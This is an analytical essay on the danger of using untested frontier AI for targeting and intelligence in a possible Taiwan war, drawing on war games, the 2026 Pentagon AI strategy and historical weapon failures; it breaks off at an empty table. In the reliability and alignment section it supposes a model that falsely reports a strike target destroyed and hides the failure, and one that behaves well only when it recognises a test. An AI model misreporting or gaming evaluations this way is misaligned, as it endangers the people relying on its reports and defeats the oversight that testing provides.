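# Using Frontier AI in a Taiwan War Before Its Reliability and Alignment Are Established

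## A war over Taiwan and the AI systems in question

Taiwan is a self-governing democracy of 23 million people that China claims as its own territory. Beijing says it would rather gain the island peacefully, but it has never renounced force. A war could bring in the United States, which supplies nearly all of Taiwan's imported weapons. The two leading builders of advanced AI would then be fighting each other. Their most capable systems, known as frontier models, are general-purpose, so the same model can summarize an intercepted message, write computer code and plan a supply route. The worry is that commanders under attack would use these models for targeting, intelligence and cyber operations before there was good evidence that the models are reliable or that they pursue what their users intend. The argument for doing so is that the side that waits for the evidence may lose.

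No such war has happened, so the available evidence comes from exercises, war games, other wars and the behavior of current models in other settings.

### The forms a war could take

The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its report *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists four options that Beijing is probably considering. The mildest is coercion short of full war, in which China would use cyberattacks and limited strikes to frighten Taipei into negotiating. The others are a missile and air campaign, a blockade, and an amphibious invasion. China could combine these options or slide from one into another.

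A blockade would cut off the imports Taiwan depends on. Two ports, Kaohsiung and Taichung, take in 72 percent of them, according to *Troubled Straits*, a shipping study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. CSIS also ran 26 war games of a blockade, in which China's opening moves ranged from coast guard crews stopping and searching merchant ships to missile attacks on American and Japanese bases, according to Defense News' *A Chinese blockade could cripple Taiwan’s electricity, war game warns* (2025). Taiwan's electricity output might fall to a fifth of its normal level, which would stop all manufacturing. In *Lights Out?*, Cancian and Heginbotham concluded that any blockade creates pressures to escalate that are hard to contain and could lead to a large-scale war.

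In a missile campaign, the PLA would strike air bases, radar sites, communications and perhaps Taiwan's leaders. It would then need to find out quickly what each strike had destroyed so it could decide whether to fire again. The Pentagon expects the PLA to struggle with this because the PLA's services coordinate poorly. Any military would be tempted to use AI to read thousands of images quickly.

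An invasion would be the hardest option and the most decisive. The PLA's own landing ships can carry only about 20,000 troops in a first wave, and military experts think that subduing the island would take 300,000 to a million or more. China might use civilian ships to make up some of the difference. For *China's civilian shadow navy practices for invasion of Taiwan* (2025), Reuters tracked six car ferries and six deck cargo ships to a beach in Guangdong in August 2025, where satellite images showed cargo ships unloading vehicles straight onto the sand. A senior Taiwanese defense official doubted that such ships would survive shoulder-fired missiles in a real landing. In the 24 games behind CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, American, Taiwanese and Japanese forces usually defeated the invasion, but at a heavy price: dozens of their ships sunk, hundreds of their aircraft destroyed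 and tens of thousands of their troops lost. Because war game results depend on the designers' assumptions, these are better read as a picture of how heavy the losses could be than as odds of victory.

Whether the United States would fight is uncertain. For decades Washington refused to say, a policy called strategic ambiguity. President Biden said several times that American forces would defend the island, while President Trump's White House has spoken only of maintaining Taiwan's defensive strength. China prepares for American intervention regardless. Lee and Blanchard (2026), in *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in ‘silent intimidation’ of Taiwan, officials say*, describe unannounced exercises in early November 2026 in which China massed more than 100 vessels and simulated attacks on other militaries. A Taiwanese security official told them that the scale suggested practice for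 a blockade and for wider operations across the western Pacific. The official spoke anonymously, for a government that stands to gain from foreign attention, and drills are a poor guide to intentions. The Pentagon believes Chinese leaders remain unsure whether the PLA could take Taiwan while holding off the United States.

### What the setting means for AI

The Taiwan Strait is only 80 to 100 miles wide, but the Pentagon estimates that PLA strikes can reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China, a range that includes American bases far out in the Pacific. American ships and aircraft would therefore have reason to stay back and fire from long range. A subsonic cruise missile takes about an hour to fly 500 nautical miles, and a ferry moving at 20 knots travels 20 nautical miles in that time. Someone would have to send the missile updated directions during its flight, or it would have to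 search for the ferry when it arrived.

New instructions may not get through. China has ground-based jammers and lasers that it can use against satellites, and the Department of War thinks China is probably developing jammers for the extremely high frequencies that American forces use for satellite communications. A drone that depends on a radio link to its pilot is useless once the enemy cuts the link, and this is the strongest practical argument for weapons that can finish a mission alone. But frontier models normally run in data centers, so jamming that pushes a navy toward autonomous weapons could also cut its ships off from its best models. Headquarters with protected cables would keep access to those models longest.

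Civilian traffic would make military targets harder to identify. Goods worth more than $2.4 trillion passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2024, about 21 percent of the world's maritime trade, and many of the ships were Chinese vessels sailing between Chinese ports. Once shooting began, much of this traffic would reroute or stay in harbor, but probably not all of it, and not immediately. The PLA has legal authority to commandeer civilian ships, and China also trains fishing crews as a maritime militia that can scout and obstruct in wartime. From above, a ferry carrying armored vehicles looks much like one carrying cars. Software trained to recognize the outlines of warships cannot distinguish the two, because that requires context, such as where the ship loaded and who was seen boarding. Frontier models are attractive for this task because they can combine images with port records and intercepted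 messages, but combining sources is also dangerous because it can make a wrong inference look well supported.

Finally, both main powers have nuclear weapons. China's stockpile of warheads was in the low 600s through 2024 and is on course to pass 1,000 by 2030. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, but the Pentagon believes that Beijing increasingly wants its arsenal to deter others from joining a conventional war as well. This makes the promise less clear and raises the risk of unintended escalation. A mistaken strike might also hit a ship, radar or satellite that a government uses to detect a nuclear attack.

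### Four kinds of system

Public debate about "military AI" tends to lump together very different systems. The simplest is a small image-recognition program that runs on a chip in a drone and is trained to pick out tanks or ships. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that automatic target recognition and navigation assistance are already routine in Ukraine. A frontier model would rarely run on the drone because it is too large and slow for the job, but engineers can use one beforehand to label training images or write the drone's code.

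A decision-support system analyzes, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from different sources and manages targets. The Pentagon made it a permanent program in March 2026. A frontier model fits easily into software like this. It can read overnight reports, answer an officer's questions in plain English, and draft a list of targets with a reason for each. A person must still approve any strike, but the model may have shaped everything that person knows about the choice.

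An agent is a model that takes a series of actions with software tools toward a goal, with little or no human input between steps. An agent told to break into the computers that schedule operations at an enemy port might map the network, find a flaw, write code to exploit it and move on to the next machine. Here the frontier model is the core of the system because the work requires improvising. The agent fires no weapon, but it could halt the port's operations or spread into a hospital on the same network.

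An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It need not contain modern AI. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can shoot down incoming missiles by itself.

The boundaries between these systems shift when software links them. For example, a decision-support system might recommend targets, which an officer approves and drones then attack. If the officer's approval is removed, the combined system selects and engages targets by itself, even though the drones haven't changed. For this reason, CSIS argues that the legal definition should cover the software that assigns targets as well as the drone. The argument is sound, and it matters for frontier models, which are far more likely to be used in that software than in the drone. It is less clear how close any army has come to full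 autonomy. The CSIS paper says that nobody has yet fielded complete autonomy aboard a drone, but some pages later it says that Russia is fielding fully autonomous systems.

### Reliability and alignment

Reliability is how consistently a system does what is required of it under stated conditions. For example, a model that sorts satellite pictures of ferries might label a passenger ferry as a troop carrier on a hazy day because it was trained on few pictures taken through haze. The error comes from the model's unreliability in haze, not from a hidden aim. Its makers can measure the problem by counting errors on hazy pictures and reduce it with better training.

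Alignment is how far a model pursues what its developers and users intend, including when it is unobserved or under pressure. Suppose a model that is excellent at reading images has to report the damage after each strike, and its training rewarded complete reports. When the image of a bombed radar site fails to load, the model reports that the radar is destroyed and leaves out the failure, because a complete report scores well and admitting a failure does not. The model would get a perfect score on a test in which every image loads, so that test would not reveal the problem. Pilots who fly past the site the next day would be in danger if the radar still works.

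Both cases are hypothetical, and in practice the two faults mix, but assessing each one requires different evidence. Testers can estimate reliability by running the system many times under realistic conditions and counting its failures. Alignment is harder to measure this way, because a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test can pass any number of tests. A reliable but misaligned model is in one respect more dangerous than an unreliable but aligned one, because people stop checking its work after it has performed well for a long time.

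### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and engineers describe human involvement by the person's place in the machine's loop of detecting, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the system waits for approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, it attacks unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene in time, or at all. The same weapon can switch between these settings. A sailor normally controls the Phalanx directly, but turns on its automatic mode when more missiles are coming in than a person can track, because waiting for approval of each shot could mean losing the ship.

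Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would drop the language of loops because it implies constant supervision, which even ordinary weapons lack. Once a pilot fires a radar-guided missile, for example, the human decision is over. Horowitz is a political scientist whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023. That policy calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force, which Horowitz explains as an informed decision by an accountable person before the weapon is used. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the 2022 US nuclear policy does promise a human in the loop.

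This argument is persuasive for missiles, because the commander knows roughly what the seeker will search for, over what stretch of sea and for how many minutes, so a judgment made in advance covers most of what can happen. It covers much less when the commander releases an agent that chooses its own steps for hours. The commander is still accountable for the result, but human control is a stronger condition than accountability, because it requires a real ability to understand, approve, correct and stop what a system does.

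Requiring an officer's signature may not ensure human control either. Suppose a model proposes 80 targets in an hour and one officer must approve each, which leaves 45 seconds per target. The officer sees the model's summary, has no time to open the images behind it, and knows that the last 300 recommendations turned out well. People in this position tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a habit called automation bias. Every strike formally has a human in the loop, but the model is choosing the targets, and the officer could stop it only with an independent reason to doubt it.

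### What a peacetime program would show first

All American weapons with autonomous functions have to pass an evaluation showing that they work as intended and rarely fail, and that commanders can use them lawfully. As Horowitz explains, some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. Spelled out for an AI system, a careful program would want to have in hand:

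- a definite task with limits, such as which targets, which waters and what weather;
- error rates under those conditions, with civilian ships wrongly marked as military counted separately from warships missed;
- trials against jamming and against an enemy who is trying to fool the sensors or plant false text in the documents a model reads;
- trials with the crews who will use it, at the pace of a real battle;
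- a way to stop it that works when communications are poor;
- a lawyer's finding that forces can use it within the laws of war;
- fresh tests whenever the supplier changes the model.

A frontier model also requires evidence that it behaves the same way when nothing suggests that anyone is testing it.

No weapon meets every item on such a list perfectly, and Horowitz grants that some accidents are inevitable. Using a model before its reliability and alignment are established means giving it a particular job while important items on the list are missing for that job. The definition specifies the job because frontier models can easily be moved from one job to another. A new missile takes years to buy, and people notice, but a model that the staff already uses to summarize supply reports can start suggesting targets the same afternoon if someone connects it to the right data and asks.

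Much of the work of connecting frontier AI to the US military is already done. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its staff access to commercial models. Within five months more than 1.3 million people had used it and had set up hundreds of thousands of agents, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). By September 2026 the platform had 1.7 million users in a workforce of about three million, and Fortune (2026) reported that military versions of ChatGPT and Grok were joining Google's Gemini there. The platform handles unclassified material, and these totals do not separate office work from military planning. In May the War Department (2026) announced agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, to put frontier AI on classified networks, which are closer to the fighting.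 There it is meant to combine data and support decisions in complex operations. According to press reports, American forces also used frontier models in their campaign during the 2026 war with Iran. The US military would therefore already be using these models when a war over Taiwan began, but it is unclear how far and how quickly the war would expand that use.

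## Why fighting would bring untested AI into use sooner

During a war, officers and officials would repeatedly face a choice about a model that looks useful for a job but has not passed its tests for that job. They could use it immediately or wait for the results. How far the war widened the use of these models would depend on those choices.

### The choice as an inequality

Suppose the tests take T days. In that time the force goes without whatever the model would have contributed, so waiting costs b × T, where b is the military benefit per day. In return, waiting lowers the chance of disaster. Let p0 be the chance of a serious failure if the force skips the tests, and p1 the chance once testers have found some faults and engineers have fixed them. If a serious failure costs L, the tests are worth (p0 − p1) × L on average. Fielding now beats waiting when

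b × T > (p0 − p1) × L

The numbers below are invented. They describe a model that labels images of ships in the Taiwan Strait as showing troop carriers or civilian vessels, in peacetime and in a war that everyone expects to last a year. Money represents everything a commander values, including lives.

| | Peacetime | Wartime |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit per day (b) | $0.1 million | $2 million |
| Length of tests (T) | 90 days | 90 days |
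| Cost of waiting (b × T) | $9 million | $180 million |
| Chance of failure without and with tests (p0, p1) | 10%, 2% | 10%, 2% |
| Loss from a failure (L) | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Value of the tests | $40 million | $160 million |
| Better choice | Wait | Field now |

In peacetime the model mostly saves analysts time. In war it helps find troop carriers before they land, so each day without it does twenty times as much harm as in peacetime. A failure also does more harm, because someone may fire a missile based on a wrong label. Fielding the model now is still better than waiting, but only slightly.

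Dividing the value of the tests by b gives the longest test worth waiting for, which is 400 days in peacetime and 80 days in the war. The 90-day program is therefore slightly too long in wartime. A 30-day program that caught the same faults would cost $60 million in lost benefit and save $160 million, so the commander should wait for it. Even a ten-day trial aimed only at the worst error, sinking a ferry full of passengers, would be worth the delay if it cut the chance of failure by more than one percentage point. These figures support shortening the tests in wartime rather than skipping them.

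Because the formula counts only the gap between p0 and p1, it favors fielding the model immediately if the tests are useless, however dangerous the model is. This could happen with a model that behaves well whenever it recognizes a test. The comparison also leaves out the option of not using the model for that job at all, which is better when the benefit over the whole war is smaller than p0 × L.

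### Who bears the loss

L should include harm to everyone, but a commander is responsible for one force and one mission. If $1.5 billion of the $2 billion wartime loss would fall on ferry passengers, other civilians and allied crews, a commander who counts only the remaining $500 million will value the tests at $40 million. The longest test worth waiting for then drops from 80 days to 20. The 30-day program would seem too slow to the commander, even though the model is as dangerous as before.

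Automated systems have already harmed allies. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, recall that American Patriot air defense batteries, running in a largely automatic mode, shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet over Iraq in 2003. In spring 2026 the US military reportedly prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board. Ruberry (2026), in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, cites an unnamed source who told CNN that the episode "almost started a war". Any fighting would have harmed the Chinese crew first, and then people far from the officers who relied on the chatbot.

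Commanders have some reasons to count these losses. The laws of war require them to weigh civilian harm, and the United States would be reluctant to anger Japan while flying from bases there. The same bias can also make commanders too cautious, because an American officer who holds back a useful tool may not count the Taiwanese who die without it.

### What changes once the shooting starts

In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) expect an invasion to open with PLA attacks on Taiwan's satellites, networks and navigation signals, followed by thousands of air and missile strikes. In another study, reported by Breaking Defense, they warned that massed Chinese drones could overwhelm American forces and that the United States could lose a war over Taiwan. Pettyjohn named AI as one of the three remedies that stood out.

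Frontier models are poorly suited to shooting down drones, which mostly takes fast, narrow software. They are more likely to be used between salvos, when staff have to work out what the last one destroyed, how many interceptors are left and what to defend next. Singapore's S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies, RSIS (2026), observes that in crises in the Taiwan Strait and elsewhere, warnings tend to arrive before anyone understands them. An officer with ten minutes and a pile of contradictory reports will want a summary, even if it comes from an untested model.

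Jamming makes small autonomy programs more useful and frontier models less useful. In Pettyjohn and Campbell's plan, Taiwan's drones start hitting the invasion fleet about 80 kilometers from the coast and attack ships within visual range only in the last 5 kilometers. Farther out, they would need autonomy to get through jamming, which is a reason to rush small programs that provide it into use. Jamming could also cut off access to frontier models. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports that OpenAI's Pentagon contract allows access only through the cloud, and that an Army project to build AI for degraded communications was still at an early stage.

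The opening strikes would also hit headquarters, killing trained staff whom the military could not quickly replace. Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that a security clearance alone takes most of a year. A model can take over reading an analyst's overnight reports the same day. But the dead analysts were also the people most likely to notice its mistakes, so b and p0 rise together. Even in peacetime, the Pentagon has too few people to check its AI. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found only three of 10 posts filled in the Pentagon's responsible-AI division in February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

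Fear that the enemy has fielded AI first could also bring untested systems into use sooner. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the American defense research organization CNA, describes PLA researchers searching US publications for weaknesses in American drone development. It also warns that American forces defending Taiwan could face autonomous Chinese swarms. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026), Annett and Giordano of the National Defense University write that this kind of competition can make an institution less willing to take the time for deep evaluation.

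Institutions do rush systems into use when they think a rival has done so, but that is a weak reason to skip tests. If the PLA has a targeting model that works, American ships are in more danger and a working American model is worth more, but the danger doesn't make a faulty American model any more reliable. If the PLA has rushed out an unreliable model, doing the same would be a mistake. But neither side can inspect the other's software, and a staff under fire would struggle to tell whether the enemy's model worked.

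Political tolerance for accidents would also rise. In peacetime, a fatal accident with a new weapon can lead to hearings and halt the program. One aircraft lost to a software fault would draw little attention in a war that destroyed hundreds, as in the CSIS invasion games. But leaders probably wouldn't tolerate every failure. A president might accept the loss of a drone squadron but react very differently to a mistaken strike on a Chinese early-warning radar.

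### The January 2026 strategy

Washington accepted much of this trade-off before any war over Taiwan. On January 9, 2026, the Pentagon, now called the Department of War (2026), sent its senior leaders and commanders an AI strategy. In it, Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told them to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" and to judge risks "as if we were at war".

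Hegseth did not define alignment, which in a bureaucracy can also mean agreement among offices, so the sentence may not be about misaligned models in the technical sense. On either reading, anyone who wants to wait has to justify the delay.

The memorandum came with dates:

| Due in 2026 | Order |
|---|---|
| February 8 (30 days) | Each service, combatant command and agency picks at least three AI projects to accelerate; service chiefs and combatant commanders appoint AI leads |
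| March 10 (60 days) | Plans for hiring and developing AI specialists |
| April 9 (90 days) | Benchmarks for the "objectivity" of models, as a main criterion for buying them |
| July 8 (180 days) | "Any lawful use" terms in contracts for AI services |
| July 9 (six months) | First demonstrations of seven "pace-setting projects" |

Two of the seven projects directly concern combat. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test ways of fighting with and against AI. Agent Network is meant to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. Hegseth also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and he created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not written into law. In a speech that month, he counted obstacles in testing and contracting among the military's "operational risks",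 according to Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

There is a serious argument for fielding AI quickly. Commercial models improve so fast that a model may be obsolete by the time a long test approves it. Small teams that give operators a tool and get feedback within days can find faults that a laboratory would miss, and finding them in a peacetime exercise does far less harm than finding them in combat in the Taiwan Strait. Early fielding of this kind is a form of testing, and it would lower p0 before a war began. It works less well for rare failures, or for ones that nobody notices at the time.

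It also depends on someone recording the failures. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the strategy measures success by the rate of adoption and ignores reliability. This is slightly overstated, because Hegseth also ordered measures of "mission impact" and criteria for sound experiments. But the memorandum sets no deadline for either, while in the speech he demanded metrics of deployment speed within 30 days. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, a law firm's briefing for contractors, advises them to expect contract decisions to depend on how quickly they can deliver and update their systems.

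The Pentagon has been slow to carry out these orders. Hegseth said in January that xAI's Grok would join GenAI.mil by the end of the month. It arrived on August 31, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The Pentagon also missed its July deadline for the demonstrations, Kane and Chaudhry write, and by mid-August it had said nothing about the projects' status. President Trump nonetheless repeated the call for rapid deployment in a June memorandum. In November the Pentagon renamed the office in charge the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The strategy is therefore good evidence of what senior officials are willing to risk, but much weaker evidence of how fast the Pentagon can move.

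### Would a short war leave time for anything new?

A military can't use a model in a war that ends before the model is connected to its networks. Kane and Chaudhry write in War on the Rocks that certifying a single system as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, and in a mid-2026 survey no Pentagon decision-maker reported doing it in under six. The 2026 campaign against Iran lasted 38 days. American forces used Anthropic's Claude in it through Maven, but Claude had been on classified networks since before the war. In a Taiwan war of similar length, American forces might likewise have to rely on the models that were already connected when it began.

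This objection applies most strongly to Taiwan's own forces. In *Taiwan's Tech Hurdles Threaten Military Capability and Potential Coalition Defense*, Chao and Bresnick (2026) reviewed nearly 50 articles on AI from the island's military journals and a think tank linked to its defense ministry. They describe a military in the early stages of adopting AI, with no common technical standards for it. They write in War on the Rocks that some of the experts they cite complain of limited network bandwidth in remote areas and too little cloud storage and computing power. A few weeks of war would not fix these problems, especially with the PLA attacking the networks.

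The objection is weaker for American forces. Frontier models are already on their networks, and staff could move one to a new job in an afternoon. Some of the delay also comes from rules that the Barrier Removal Board could waive overnight, though waivers would not fix a shortage of engineers. The war might also be long, since a blockade could last for months, which would be enough time to connect new systems and run at least some tests on them.

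If a war is short enough to end before the tests do, the choice is between using the model untested and not using it. In the wartime example, 30 days of use would bring $60 million in benefit against an expected loss of $200 million (10 percent of $2 billion), assuming the fault shows up early. The model should not be used for that job unless its benefit is more than about $6.7 million a day. A commander who believes that this month will decide the war may well think the benefit is that large.

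### Trust, delay and civilian lives

Commanders have their own reasons to refuse a bad tool. Kane and Chaudhry argue that operators bypass systems they don't trust, so rushing out a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped may slow its adoption. Such distrust limits the harm from failures that people can see. A crew will stop launching a drone that keeps flying into the sea, but a false report that a radar is destroyed doesn't alert the staff to the error. The Patriot crews of 2003 trusted their system too much, having learned to accept its output.

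People who favor speed argue that delay also kills, and they have a point about Taiwan. Pettyjohn and Campbell think massed drones could stop an invasion at the water's edge, and every troop carrier that gets through puts more soldiers ashore. At a forum in October 2026, defense company executives urged Taiwan to acquire autonomous capabilities to cut decision time in war, according to Focus Taiwan's *Defense company executives underscore autonomous capabilities at forum* (2026). Unlike Pettyjohn and Campbell, the executives have products to sell. Pettyjohn and Campbell's CNAS proposal is also more careful. They want Taiwan to field drones early by buying them in quantity now, but also to train hard with them and to test and refine the whole concept before any war.

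The benefit may also be smaller than supporters assume. CNAS's *Swarms over the Strait* (2024) describes drones as important in a fight for Taiwan, but as an evolution of existing ways of war. Chao and Bresnick want Taiwan's forces to use more AI, but they also want the defense ministry's AI office to focus on force-wide governance and clear priorities, not only on adoption.

Finally, better targeting might spare civilians. The fair comparison is with exhausted analysts sorting ferries from troop carriers in the third week of a war, and a good model could make fewer mistakes than they do. If it does, more civilians and soldiers will die if it is held back. But someone has to measure the error rates. The latest public figures that Kane and Chaudhry could find for Maven are from 2024, when it identified objects correctly 60 percent of the time in Army evaluations, compared with 84 percent for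 human analysts. The software may have improved a great deal since then. Until someone repeats the comparison, the hope of sparing civilians is a reason to run that test before using the software in a war.

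## Earlier weapons fielded before they were ready

American forces have gone to war before with weapons that were poorly tested or still unreliable. Official histories and inquiries describe four of them in detail: a torpedo and an antiaircraft fuze from the Second World War, a rifle from the Vietnam War, and the Patriot air defense system. These cases show why fielding a weapon early sometimes works and sometimes gets people killed.

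### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the newest torpedo American submarines had when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941. It had three faults, each of which hid the next: it ran too deep, its magnetic exploder sometimes went off too early, and its contact exploder often failed when the torpedo hit a ship squarely. In the Navy's official history, *U.S. Navy Bureau of Ordnance in World War II*, Rowland and Boyd (1953) blame unrealistic tests by the bureau that developed the weapon.

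The magnetic exploder was meant to sense a ship's hull and set off the torpedo beneath it, where there was no armor. In May 1926 a torpedo with this exploder sank an old submarine. Rowland and Boyd write that the first shot sank it, while the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective* reports two shots, one of which passed under the target without exploding. The Navy did not test the exploder with a live warhead again before the war.

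The depth fault went uncorrected because the instrument used to measure depth had the same fault. A recorder inside the torpedo calculated depth from water pressure, but the pressure where it took in water differed from the pressure at the torpedo's true depth. The same error affected the depth control, so the torpedo ran about ten feet too deep while the recorder showed the intended depth. Engineers sometimes checked the depth by firing torpedoes through nets, but when the nets and the recorder disagreed, they believed the recorder. In 1938, half the torpedoes in a destroyer exercise off California malfunctioned, and many came up with mud from the bottom, 90 feet down, on their noses. The bureau's investigator blamed poor maintenance or rough handling.

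Submarine captains complained as soon as the war began that their torpedoes ran too deep. In the summer of 1942 the Navy's top commander ordered new net tests, which proved them right, and on August 1 the bureau announced that the torpedoes ran ten feet deeper than set. Once the depth was corrected, torpedoes came close enough to their targets to reveal the second fault. The magnetic exploder could go off as much as 50 feet short of the hull, which looked like a hit through a periscope. Captains thought this happened to about 10 percent of their torpedoes, while the bureau, working from combat reports, estimated no more than 2 percent.

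In July 1943 Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, ordered crews to disable the torpedoes' magnetic feature. That left the contact exploder, whose firing pin could jam on a hard, direct hit. On the day of the order, the submarine *Tinosa* fired 15 torpedoes at a large Japanese tanker. Its crew claimed 12 hits, but only the first two salvos exploded. Submariners at Pearl Harbor then fired torpedoes into a cliff and dropped warheads onto steel plates until they reproduced the fault. By January 1944, 25 months after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the torpedoes worked well.

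For most of that time, the statistics had supported the bureau. A mid-1943 report from the submarine command itself listed only nine contact failures in more than 1,800 shots. According to Defense Media Network, American submarines claimed 211 sinkings in the Pacific in 1942, but Japanese records later confirmed only 109. Some of the difference must come from captains misjudging what they saw at night, but the Navy was still judging its torpedoes partly by sinkings that had never happened. The crews' distrust also outlasted the faults, and when the bureau sent out improved magnetic exploders, submariners would not give them a fair trial.

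### The proximity fuze

The same bureau was also responsible for one of the war's most successful weapons, the proximity fuze. Ordinary antiaircraft shells exploded a set number of seconds after firing, and a small error in the setting made them burst too far away to do harm. The proximity fuze was a tiny radio in the shell's nose that detonated the shell within about 70 feet of an aircraft. Work on it began in August 1940.

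The bureau decided to accept the fuze if it worked half the time. Rowland and Boyd call this standard ridiculously low by normal measures, but such a shell would still be far better than the old ones. In January 1942, 52 percent of a test batch burst correctly near the water after a five-mile flight, and the bureau ordered pilot production. It committed over $50 million before anyone had tried the fuze against a real target.

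The Navy was willing to tolerate duds half the time, but the safety standard was much stricter. The designers allowed no more than one burst at the gun's muzzle in a million rounds, according to *APL and the VT Fuze*, a history by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which developed the fuze. A muzzle burst could kill the gun crew, whereas a dud only wasted a shell.

Testing continued as the factories started up. In August 1942 the cruiser *Cleveland* destroyed all three of its target drones with four bursts. That October the factories were making 500 fuzes a day, and the Navy flew a tenth of them across the country for test firing. Three of the laboratory's scientists, newly commissioned as naval officers, traveled with the first 5,000 shells and helped train the crews. The cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese bomber with the shells in January 1943.

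At first, Allied forces used the fuze only over water, to keep duds out of enemy hands. This also kept shells from bursting early above friendly troops. Even late in the war, the Army had no sure way to prevent such bursts, according to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*. The Allies also held the fuze back from the Atlantic and Mediterranean for about six months, partly so that they could correct any defects that appeared in the Pacific.

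The early proximity fuzes had batteries that could die within three months in the South Pacific, and waves could set off shells fired at low-flying torpedo planes. Improved fuzes that addressed both problems were ready in May 1944. Even before then, the fuzes were effective. In 1943 a quarter of the Navy's 5-inch antiaircraft rounds had them, and Rowland and Boyd credit those rounds with 51 percent of the kills, which makes each about three times as effective as a round with a time fuze. Gunners often overcount their kills, but that would probably have inflated the count for both types.

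### The M16 rifle

The Army's problems with the M16 began with a change of gunpowder. DuPont could not mass-produce the original powder to specification, as Time's *Defense Powder Pains* reported in 1967, so most of the ammunition came to use another company's powder. The U.S. Army's *Report of the M16 Rifle Review Panel* (1968) found that the tests of alternative powders had not accounted for the rifle's rate of fire. In June 1964 the Army approved the new powder, which made the rifle fire faster, and the overall malfunction rate rose. In December 1966, a year after approving the M16 for infantry battalions in Vietnam, the Army adopted a new part to slow the rate of fire.

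The M16 had other problems besides its powder. According to the Army panel, the hardest jam to clear, a spent cartridge stuck in the chamber, became rarer in tests after the powder changed. Marines in Vietnam reported it more often than testers did, and the panel pointed to their rifles' chambers, which had no chrome lining and had pitted. According to HistoryNet, troops also had no chamber brushes or cleaning kits made for the weapon. In one inspection, about 65 percent of the Marines' M16s were unserviceable because of pitted chambers. Chrome-lined chambers arrived in September 1967, 39 months after the powder change. They reduced sticking but made some other malfunctions more common.

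Bartocci, writing in Small Arms Review, blames the M16's problems on prejudice and negligence among the Army's ordnance officials. The record also fits a more ordinary explanation, that each organization checked only its own part without anyone checking that the parts worked together. Testers had earlier found cartridges that did not fit the rifle properly because nobody had told the ammunition maker about a change to the chamber. Training was also poorly coordinated, and one brigade received its M16s ten days before it left for Vietnam.

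According to Bunk, a history website, soldiers complained about the rifle in letters to their parents, who forwarded them to their representatives in Congress, and in 1967 a House subcommittee opened an inquiry. In a survey that year of nearly 1,600 men who carried the rifle, 85 percent said it performed well in Vietnam, according to Defense Media Network. But a rifle that works for most men most of the time can still fail often enough to be a scandal, and the survey could not include soldiers who had died with jammed rifles.

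### The Patriot system in 1991 and 2003

Patriot is the closest parallel to how a military might misuse a frontier model, because the Army gave a working system a new job. Its designers built it to shoot down Soviet aircraft in Europe, where it would run for only a few hours at each site. In the 1991 Gulf War, it stayed in one place for days and had to stop Iraqi Scud missiles, which flew at about five times the speed of sound.

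GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) describes the resulting failure at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the computer converted that count into seconds to predict where a missile would appear next. A binary computer cannot store one tenth exactly, just as one third has no exact decimal form. Patriot cut the number off after 24 binary digits, which lost about a ten-millionth of a second at each tick. The error grew to 0.0034 seconds in an hour and 0.34 seconds in 100 hours. Because a Scud travels more than a mile each second, the error shifted the radar's search area by 55 meters after eight hours and 137 meters after 20. Beyond about 20 hours, the radar was searching in the wrong place, and after 100 hours the shift was 687 meters.

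The Army had two weeks' warning that the Patriot could lose its targets. On February 11, Israeli data showed that the system's search area had shifted by a fifth of its size after eight hours. The error grew steadily, and the system lost its target at a shift of one half, so it would fail after 20 hours. Nobody in the program office calculated that limit, because officials assumed that crews did not run the system for so long. They released corrected software on February 16, and on February 21 they warned crews about "very long run times" without saying how long that was. On February 25, a battery that had been running for over 100 hours failed to track a Scud, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The new software arrived the next day. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have reset its clock.

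Patriot made the opposite error in 2003, when it shot down two friendly jets over Iraq. An air defense system can fail to fire at a real missile, or it can fire at a friendly aircraft. Setting it to fire more readily makes the first error less likely but can make the second more likely. Both errors would be dangerous from the start of a war over Taiwan, because Chinese missiles and allied aircraft would be in the air at the same time.

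### Why the fuze succeeded

| Weapon | What tests had left out | Why forces used it anyway | Time to correct | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
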